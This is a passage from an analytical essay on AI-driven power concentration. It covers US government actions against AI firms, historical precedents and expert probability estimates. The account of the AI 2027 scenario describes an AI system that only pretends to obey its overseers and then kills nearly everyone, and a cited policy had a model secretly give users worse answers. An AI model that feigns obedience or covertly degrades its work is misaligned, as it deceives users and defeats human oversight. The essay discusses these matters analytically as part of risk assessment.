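The dispute also roughly shows how much the government already depends on these companies. The department could dismiss Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems almost immediately. Even so, the department allowed six months to remove Claude. Days before calling the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Judge Lin pointed out that this would have treated Anthropic as essential.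 Officials also kept discussing the use of Anthropic's next model, Mythos, with the company after labelling it a threat. If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, the department could not have replaced it and would have had to either force it to cooperate or accept its terms.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary framework under which AI companies would show the government their most advanced models before release. The order was explicitly not meant to create a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

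Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique found only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that officials had spent hours begging the company to work with them and that export controls were a last resort.

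The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company offered to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign teams of researchers to the government's concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

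The government plainly prevailed here. A company worth nearly $1 trillion withdrew its main product within hours of getting a letter, although it publicly rejected the reasons. The episode is evidence against the view that AI companies are already beyond the reach of the state.

The episode is much weaker evidence about a company with a secret lead. The order restricted foreigners' access and did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models for research. A developer that planned to keep its best systems for itself could have obeyed fully and continued its work. On June 26, while the public was still locked out, the government restored access to Mythos for more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. Officials wanted to use a model they considered too dangerous for general use, which is how a government would start to become dependent on a developer.

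### Approval without a licensing law

The government got nearly everything it asked of OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing a legal order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman said this wasn't how OpenAI wanted to release models in the long term. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and the administration cleared it for wide release on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released it broadly the next day.

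Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does, although Congress never passed a law to that effect. The administration finished its framework around the start of August and declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether developers may share their models with foreign governments.

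The request may amount to licensing in practice, even though a company could refuse it. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a statute behind it. That is probably right, but a court can rule only if somebody sues. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects the companies have concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and an open quarrel with the administration could have derailed the offering. Conner makes a similar point about OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

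De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to review dangerous technology before release, as they have done for decades with encryption. She objects to the present arrangement, under which a company has to stay on good terms with the White House. Under the older rules, the thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, were public and only the methods of assessment were secret, so a company could tell in advance whether the rules applied to it.

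The framework gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, but it does not require a review if the developer never intends to release the model. The government has therefore gained more control over the products a company sells than over its internal use of AI, where a dangerous lead would develop.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes slightly further. Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists three further controls: an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor,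 and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The companies therefore gave up very little, although Amodei and Altman had both called for government guardrails. The accord will matter more if an auditor with access to unreleased models finds a serious problem and someone outside the company learns of it, but the text has the auditor report to a committee of the company's own board.

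### Government stakes and nationalisation

The US government has not nationalised an AI company so far, though some people expect it to take over the companies before any of them becomes a threat. Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have compelled Anthropic to supply its technology without changing who owned the company.

In July, however, Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was considering a government stake in AI companies. Populists on the left and right liked the idea, as did the companies, but the media owner Michael Bloomberg attacked it. The companies' enthusiasm is a reason to doubt that a stake would restrain them. A government that owns shares makes money when profits are high, so it has less reason to tax the company or help its competitors. It would gain control only if its shares carried enough votes to appoint directors.

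Executives and a political leader might both benefit from an alliance. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), argues that large technology companies and populist politicians both want weaker regulators and courts because these institutions slow them down. Their motives differ, but each benefits when the other succeeds. Such an alliance would be more dangerous than an ambitious company or president alone, since each partner would remove one of the main checks on the other.

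Events since Fortunato wrote in April only partly fit Fortunato's argument. Anthropic and the administration both had reasons to want fewer rules, yet they spent much of the year fighting. A federal judge stopped the government from punishing the company. An executive who helps a president weaken the courts therefore gives up the company's best protection against that president. Executives might miss this, or expect to remain in favour, as business allies of strong rulers often have.

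### Election money and a seat at the G7

Companies also try to influence the governments that are supposed to control them. In ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, sees a struggle for power. His main U.S. example is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, or their executives, backed different candidates.

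The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, so the money did not buy the result most of the industry presumably wanted. Some of the spending also cancelled out because the companies were on different sides. Mukunda replies that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes, and that fear of this can influence how they vote. This is plausible, but he names no legislator who has changed a vote for this reason.

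The industry could afford to spend more on campaigns. Spending $29 million in each of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives would cost about $12.6 billion, little more than 1% of what companies now spend in a year on AI chips and data centres. Campaign money tends to have less effect as the amount grows, and voters may resent a candidate whose money obviously comes from an unpopular industry. Even so, this spending would be a cheap way to stop a law that threatened the companies' main business, especially if they agreed on what they wanted.

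Mukunda's other example is the G7 summit at Evian in June, which executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. He says the national leaders there treated the executives as peers. Because he thinks power is zero-sum, he concludes that elected leaders must have lost some of it if they treat company heads as equals.

The timing of the summit undermines the example. Altman and Hassabis were photographed there with Trump on June 17, five days after the Commerce Department's letter, so Amodei was meeting with heads of government while Trump's administration was keeping his company's best products switched off. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, France's President Macron warned at the lunch about the damage if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". He evidently took the American government's power over AI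 more seriously than that of the executives at the table.

For a country such as France, it makes little practical difference whether the company or Washington cuts off the service, because its citizens can't vote out either one. France can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are only months behind American ones, but then it has to consider China's government instead.

### How far the East India Company is a precedent

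Mukunda compares the AI companies to the British East India Company, which began in 1600 as a trading business with a royal charter. It later minted coins, ran courts and commanded an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's. In 1765 it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it raised them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of British MPs owned its shares or took its pay. Britain nationalised it only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, taking over its territory and army in 1858.

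The East India Company shows how a business can acquire the powers of a state without attacking the state that created it. After the company defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in battle, he granted it Bengal's taxes, which then helped to pay for its soldiers. When it was close to bankruptcy in the early 1770s, Parliament lent it £1.4 million, partly because its failure would have hurt so many people in Britain. An AI company whose collapse would bring down the stock market could expect similar help from its government.

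Mukunda's claim that the company answered only to its shareholders is much less convincing. The 1773 loan came with a law that put the company's government in India under some supervision. In 1784 Parliament created a board of ministers to oversee the company's political and military business. The company's army had been under this oversight for nearly twenty years when it reached 260,000 men around 1803. In 1833 Parliament ended the company's trade altogether and left it to govern India on Britain's behalf. The shareholders in the Commons therefore did not prevent regulation, though they may well have delayed it. Britain had considerable control over the company for decades before 1858, but rarely used it to protect Indians, who had no vote.

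The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that technology giants are becoming instruments of state power, as the East India Company was for the British crown, and calls Nvidia a tool of American policy under Trump. The order against Anthropic fits this account better than it fits Mukunda's. Both accounts are bad for people in other countries, since a company and its government can dominate them together.

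The most obvious difference between AI companies and the East India Company is force. No AI company has an army or territory, and none can collect taxes. The historian William Dalrymple, in an essay that DT Next reprinted, thinks Big Tech is in many ways as powerful as the East India Company at its height, and observes that Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion roughly equals Germany's GDP. But market value reflects all of Nvidia's expected future profits, while GDP measures one year of production. Common Dreams quotes Dalrymple's view that governments can still break up such companies and lack only the courage. The Trump administration was willing to confront a company in June, but it restricted a product and left the company's size alone.

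Distance also affects how well a government can control a company. A letter from London took up to six months to reach Calcutta, so the company's men in India could start a war before anyone at home knew of it. The Commerce Department's order, by contrast, took effect on the evening it arrived. Very fast AI research could recreate something like the old delay. If research ran 20 times as fast as today, as in Cotra's illustration, officials who learned of a new model a month late would have missed the equivalent of 20 months of research at today's pace.

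The rebellion that ended the East India Company's rule began among its own Indian soldiers, and Britain took over because the mutiny showed that the company had failed as a ruler. An AI company might not be vulnerable in this way. If machines replaced soldiers, as theorists of AI-enabled coups expect, the company would have no human troops who could mutiny.

### A single company or a single government

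Who controls the government matters more when the government can easily control AI companies. Anthropic's two restrictions covered mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, both of which would be very useful to a president who wanted to stay in power illegally. A government that can force any developer to obey can also force it to drop such restrictions. A company's refusal is a poor safeguard too, because its chief executive is unelected and could change the policy at any time.

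A government that controls model releases could also abuse its power less visibly. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee the newest models before an election while withholding them from the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Neither has happened, as far as anyone knows, but a secret framework would make such abuses hard to discover. The James Madison Institute similarly argues that if a company can earn nothing from a new model until the White House approves it, officials can demand almost anything in return, perhaps sensible safety measures at first and later control over the model's answers about politics.

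Amodei says he worries about both companies and governments. When the CBS interviewer Jo Ling Kent asked in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he answered that one government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some form of oversight or joint governance by several democracies, which he said would take years to build. The newsletter Obsolete, which printed the exchange, criticizes his answer, comparing him to an entrepreneur who has built the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to letting governments have a say in its use. It also notes that he thinks AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year.

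Amodei's company obeyed the June order the same evening, so Obsolete goes too far in concluding that he would never fully submit to any government. But Obsolete is right that if powerful AI arrives in one or two years and joint governance takes longer, the companies and Washington will share control during the period that matters most. Whatever his motives, Amodei's preferred answer would leave Anthropic's position largely unchanged until joint governance is in place. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. Such a law would take less time to create than a treaty, but Congress has not yet passed one.

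In the Atlantic Council's outline of such a law, the executive would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send the finding to committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the shutdown lasted only 19 days. The written finding would have helped more, because the letter gave no specific account of the danger and a finding would have given members of Congress something to question.

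## How likely experts think extreme concentration is, and how far to trust the estimates

Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, notes in her announcement of it, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, that people who worry about the problem disagree about whom to worry about. Some fear the head of an AI company most, and others a head of state. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, says that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full time and expresses uncertainty about how big it is. The published estimates come from only a few individuals and one large survey that asked about something much broader.

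### One forecaster's 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus for Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will eventually control humanity's future. The estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment.

If the probabilities of the routes simply add up, at least half of the 23% (11.5 to 15 percentage points) involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts alone add up to only about 8%. The main obstacle to these is the company's own government, which could notice the company's growing power and end it.

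An autocrat has fewer obstacles at home than a president, since there are no free elections or independent courts to get rid of first. But the most obvious candidate, China, is well behind in computing power. A forecast for the whole century has to allow for China catching up, or for another powerful country becoming an autocracy. So someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should give this route a lower probability than someone who expects it in 2070, but the 23% estimate isn't broken down by when superintelligence arrives.

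The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether a president and a company would form an alliance. The Trump administration spent much of the year fighting Anthropic, then signed an accord with Anthropic and five other companies in September. Such an alliance would be unstable, because each partner would have reason to fear what the other might do after they had won.

The low figure for company leaders assumes that the government could stop a company and that it would see the danger in time. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that the government has the means to stop one. The second claim has much less support, because government review covers models that a company wants to release and not those it keeps for its own use. Anyone who expects the decisive lead to develop in secret should probably give an estimate above 8%.

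All these figures have wide ranges. To produce them, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. This is a sensible way to catch inconsistencies. For example, somebody might feel that a route has a 10% chance, then estimate its steps one at a time and find that they multiply to 2%. But the model contains no information that its author didn't already have, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent confirmation.

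The cut-off of 25 people also affects what the forecast counts. The Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party usually has about 25 members, so whether a Chinese victory would count depends on how many of them really make the decisions. If 10,000 families owned all the machines and everyone else had lost all influence, that would not count. The forecast therefore mostly covers seizures of power and victories by one state, and much less of the slow loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

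### A survey of 272 experts

The largest survey on the subject is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. It recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three.

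The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like rights and democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

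These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Power centralization ranked fourth on severity, though the top four were almost tied. The 95% interval for its chance of catastrophe is 12.1% to 24.8%. Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to pick the three risks that worried them most, and 23.5% chose power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One participant called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

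The 18% estimate for 2030 includes outcomes much milder than a small group taking over the world. The category's full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes increased inequality. The threshold for catastrophe is also low by the standards of this debate, since a loss of $100 billion, less than 0.1% of one year's world GDP, is enough to meet it. "Authoritarian lock-in" is one of the examples of catastrophic harm, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it might belong with events that kill more than 100 million people. The published average doesn't separate the probability of lock-in from that of much milder outcomes.

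There is also reason to think the experts' probabilities are too high across the board. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. Adding these up gives at least

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

catastrophes expected in five years. Saeri and colleagues rightly warn that the risks are correlated, so nobody should calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe as if they were independent. But correlation doesn't change the expected number. One disaster could count under several headings, which makes the total less extreme than it looks. Even so, it implies a far more disastrous five years than most people are preparing for.

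Saeri and colleagues list several reasons why the figures might be inflated. The participants were specialists in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasting. Some had volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a standard that would treat 1.8% and 18% as consistent.

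An average can also hide sharp disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found such disagreement about catastrophic outcomes, and power centralization is among the risks they single out. If three-quarters of a hypothetical panel put the chance at 4% and the rest put it at 60%, the average would be 18%, an estimate that nobody on the panel holds.

The ranking is more useful than the probabilities, because general pessimism would raise the estimates for all 24 risks together. Different experts rated different risks, with 34 to 163 rating each, so a risk could still rank high because the experts who rated it were more pessimistic. But all the experts named their top three concerns, and power centralization ranked high there too. The study is decent evidence that people who work on AI risk consider concentrated power one of the main dangers.

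Other surveys mostly measure different things. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, more than half thought that authoritarian control of populations through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they weren't estimating its probability in that question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and experienced forecasters tried to change each other's minds, was about mass death and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century. That estimate wouldn't include a world in which humanity survived under the permanent rule of ten people, which is the kind of outcome that people worried about concentrated power want to avoid.

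### AI 2027 as a forecast

The best-known forecast in this field, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which an invented American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence in a race with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. They wrote the story one period at a time, without a particular ending in mind. After finishing the first ending, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

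Control of OpenBrain's systems passes to a committee of about ten government officials and company executives, who must decide how to respond to signs that the newest system is misaligned. In the "race" ending, they carry on. The system only pretends to obey them, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone, including the committee, with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop, bring in outside researchers and replace the system with one that does obey. The committee then commands an army of superintelligences that nobody else can resist, but it allows the 2028 election to go ahead and doesn't set up a dictatorship. An AI-assisted coup later topples the Chinese government, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

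The hopeful ending depends almost entirely on how ten people choose to behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that some of the ten might object to dictatorship on principle, and that any of them might fear the others would turn on them next, but don't claim to know that a real committee would show such restraint. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same organisation by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, sums up the prediction of *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which puts even the hopeful ending in the second category.

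A scenario like this gives no probability for either ending, and people often read its dates as firmer than they are. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a good deal. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, even though they think there's an 85% chance that human-level AI won't arrive that year.

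Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable, because each added event could turn out differently. A scenario can still show whether its steps fit together, and this one reveals a gap that a percentage alone would hide. Solving the technical problem leaves the committee in charge, and the technology doesn't determine what the committee does next.

The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* is much more pessimistic, and gives a probability of more than 50% that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. Its author built a simulation of how fast AI displaces workers, and argues that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure respond too slowly to correct the problem. In the simulation, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways and asks readers to attack the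 assumptions. The assumed speed of displacement deserves scrutiny, because US unemployment and productivity figures from 2026 show little sign yet of workers being replaced in large numbers.

### What happens when uncertain steps multiply

Many arguments about concentration need several things to happen in turn, so one natural way to estimate the probability is to estimate each step and multiply. The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. All the numbers in this table are invented:

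| Step, given that the earlier ones happen | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research causes an intelligence explosion | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One developer gets far ahead | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Someone uses that lead to take power | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Nobody can reverse it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **All four** | **0.6%** | **2.1%** | **7.1%** |

Each of the first three steps is 1.5 times as likely in the high column as in the middle one, and two-thirds as likely in the low column. Hardly anybody could show that the chance of one developer getting far ahead is 0.30 rather than 0.45. Yet small differences like this, all in the same direction, raise the final estimate from 0.6% in the low column to 7.1% in the high column, about elevenfold before rounding. Two people who agree about almost everything could therefore still fall on opposite sides of a threshold set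 by a government.

The multiplication can also go wrong when the steps share a cause. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast case the first three steps have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and in the slow case 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, exactly as in the middle column. But the chance of all four steps is now

0.7 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 4.3%

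which is twice the earlier answer. Almost all of it comes from the fast case, where everything goes wrong together. Somebody who estimates each step separately and forgets that an intelligence explosion makes a large lead more likely will get too low a number, however careful the individual estimates are.

Because of such problems, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) refuse to give a number in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They examine how AI might lead to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment, and say each step needs its own argument because evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the whole path. In the case of concentrated power, recent models' skill at breaking into computers is good evidence that AI could help someone seize power, but it isn't evidence about whether a chief executive would try or whether the army would stand aside.

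### Conditions, routes and precedents

People often drop the conditions when they repeat an estimate. The 23% from nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved, so the unconditional probability depends on how likely those conditions are. With hypothetical chances of 70% and 60%, the result is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23, or about 10%. At 50% and 30% it is about 3%, and at 90% each it is about 19%. A full estimate would also add the chance of extreme concentration in worlds where the conditions fail, since an autocrat might gain that much power with AI that falls short of superintelligence or is only mostly reliable.

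In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers take the quickest and least demanding path to advanced AI. He hopes the risk will be lower, but thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. The 50% therefore assumes no significant extra precautions. It also describes a different event, in which AI systems take power for themselves. It can't be added to the 23%, which applies only if the alignment problem has been solved and such a takeover is much less likely.

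Adding up routes has its own problems. If a president and a company head seize power together and the president then gets rid of the company head, a forecaster could count it as an alliance or as a president acting alone, and a careless one might count it twice. Routes can also block each other, since only one group can end up in control of everything. Psychologists have found that people tend to give a higher total when they judge an event as a list of separate possibilities than as a whole. A list of routes, like the one nonplus uses, therefore tends to raise the estimate, whereas a long chain of steps tends to lower it.

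No group has ever controlled humanity's future, so we can't correct poor intuitions about the odds in the usual way, by checking how often similar things have happened. The closest historical comparisons are reassuring but hard to apply. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 (roughly $14,000 per person in today's money) had ever fallen. The author now has doubts about this because of Turkey.

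Even a perfect record does not imply a probability of zero. By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has happened *k* times in *n* trials has a (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If there have been 1,500 country-years of rich democracy (a round number for illustration) and no failures, the chance that a particular rich democracy falls is 1 in 1,502 each year, or about 5% over 75 years. Counting Turkey, a disputed case, as one failure almost doubles the 75-year figure, to nearly 10%.

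It isn't obvious which way to adjust this figure. The fall of one democracy is far short of control over humanity's future, which is a reason to lower the figure when estimating the chance of extreme concentration. But in all those country-years the government depended on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and the argument for expecting extreme concentration is that AI could end this dependence. The more convincing people find that argument, the less weight they will give the historical record, so the record can't settle the dispute.

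### Whether anyone is qualified to say

Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers shouldn't guide policy at all. Their 2024 essay was about forecasts of human extinction from AI, but the argument applies just as well to extreme concentration. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes, and engineers can estimate the chance that a bridge will fail because there is a tested theory of how bridges fail. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases and no accepted theory, so in their view the forecasters are only expressing a feeling as a number. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't help much, because AI experts lack the same evidence and theory.

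A good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem either. Forecasters earn their reputations on elections, prices and wars, where there are many questions and the answers are known within months. Telling whether someone's 2% should have been 7% would take something like a hundred comparable cases, and there will be at most one case of extreme concentration. If it never happens, nobody can be sure of that until the end of the century, and forecasters who said 2% and 23% can both claim to have been right. If it does happen, those who gain power may decide what anyone is allowed to publish about it.

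This objection is a strong reason not to treat 23% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to leave probabilities out of policy. A government that does nothing is still behaving as if the chance were small, and not stating the number makes that assumption harder to criticise.

Many decisions don't need a precise figure anyway. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk, and suppose that losing control of the future to a small group would be as bad as losing one year of world GDP, $110 trillion. (Most people would surely say it was far worse.) If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worth having when the risk is above

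$10 billion / (0.1 × $110 trillion) = 0.09%

and practically every estimate mentioned here is higher than that. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 9%, and then it matters a great deal whether one believes 2.1%, 7.1% or 23%. Unreliable estimates can therefore justify cheap precautions, such as audits of what a model has learned to obey, much more easily than expensive ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to part of this, which is that precautions can do harm as well as cost money. They fear that restrictions on AI could lead to lasting government control, which could increase the same risk the restrictions are meant to reduce. In that case, a rough probability of disaster can't show whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk. For measures like these, it is more useful to debate how they would work than whether the overall risk is 5% or 20%.

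### Questions that could be scored sooner

Forecasters could be more useful by asking about events that would have to happen before extreme concentration, or that would make one route to it much more likely. The thresholds and dates below are suggestions, but each question would have an answer within a few years.

| Question | Position in 2026 | Route it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Will Chinese companies own over 15% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028? | Just over 5% | An autocracy overtakes the democracies |
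| Will the US government hold voting shares in a frontier developer by the end of 2028? | President Trump was reportedly considering a stake in July | An alliance of president and company |
| Will an AI company openly defy a government order about its models for 30 days? | None has | A company leader acting alone |
| Will one developer stay at the top of Epoch AI's index for six months? | Since GPT-4, the longest lead has been a little over three months | Any route that needs a large lead |
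| Will any company's revenue pass 1% of world GDP by 2030? | Walmart's is about 0.6% | Gradual concentration of wealth |
| Will pay for labour fall below half of US GDP by 2030? | Around 60% | Gradual loss of leverage |

The revenue question comes from a baseline that 80,000 Hours uses to describe how widely power is spread today. The question is easy to score, but a retailer could exceed the revenue threshold without having unusual power.

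Questions like these need an agreed source for the answer. Stead and Hobbs say three firms hold more than two-thirds of AI computing power, while by Epoch AI's figures, five firms hold 71%. The two counts evidently measure different things, and a forecaster who didn't say which one would decide the question could claim success using whichever fit the forecast.

The answers should change people's estimates but may still leave them far apart. Suppose an event is three times as likely in worlds that are heading for extreme concentration as in worlds that aren't. If it happens, someone who started at 2.1% should move to about 6%, and someone who started at 23% should move to about 47%. They may also disagree about how far to move, because the factor of three is itself a judgement. It would take several such events, all of them evidence for the same outcome, to bring their estimates close together.

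The most important indicator is how long each company has been using its most capable model internally before anyone outside gets access. This would be a better measure than rankings of released models, which miss a private lead, but it is also one of the hardest to observe, and at present only the companies know it. The outside auditors they agreed to in September could record it. If the auditors published even the number of months, forecasters could predict a figure that bears directly on whether one company is pulling ahead of the others.

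## Whether spreading AI more widely would reduce the danger

Giving more people control of AI would make power less concentrated, but it could also make AI harder to keep safe. A government can watch three developers much more easily than a hundred, and a company well ahead of its rivals can spend months making a new model safe without losing its lead. Many developers of similar strength would limit each other's power, but each would fall behind by pausing, and dangerous capabilities would reach more people. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (2026), Altman warned in September that people could lose control to AI altogether, or that one person or company could use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. He wants a "narrow middle path" between the two.

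How many people should have an AI capability depends on the harm it could do. Suppose each organisation with a model that can design a pandemic has a 1% chance a year of causing one, on purpose or by accident. With three such organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3% a year. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% figure is invented, but the example shows why few people want to publish such a model. The same reasoning does not justify restricting a model that gives good legal or political advice, because one more well-advised person does little harm and may help to restrain the others.

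Competition can push AI companies to adopt good practices as well as to rush. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example also induces its rivals to race.

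### Who should have access

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski thinks AI could well enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work on frontier AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he cites an Anthropic policy that could make its AI give worse answers, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski's objection was that the company had assumed it was entitled to set such a policy.

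He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and donors would pool computers, models and staff so that scientists could work near the frontier without joining a secretive company. His precedent is the internet, which grew on open protocols that no company owned. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest developers, so it could not stop a leader from extending its lead. But it could train people who understand frontier systems and don't depend on a developer for their pay, and every remedy that relies on outside auditors needs such people.

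Dean Ball argues for a balance of power, not the greatest possible decentralization. He writes that America's founders tried to set ambition against ambition so that nobody could dominate the rest. He considers the balance wrong if any malicious person can easily harm thousands, or if people lack control over the tools they use to exercise their freedom. He would keep collective restrictions narrow and make an AI system's high-stakes actions traceable to a responsible person or organization, while still letting people use AI anonymously in many settings. Ball admits that his principles conflict, and he has not yet explained who would have the authority to limit a company such as OpenAI, his employer.

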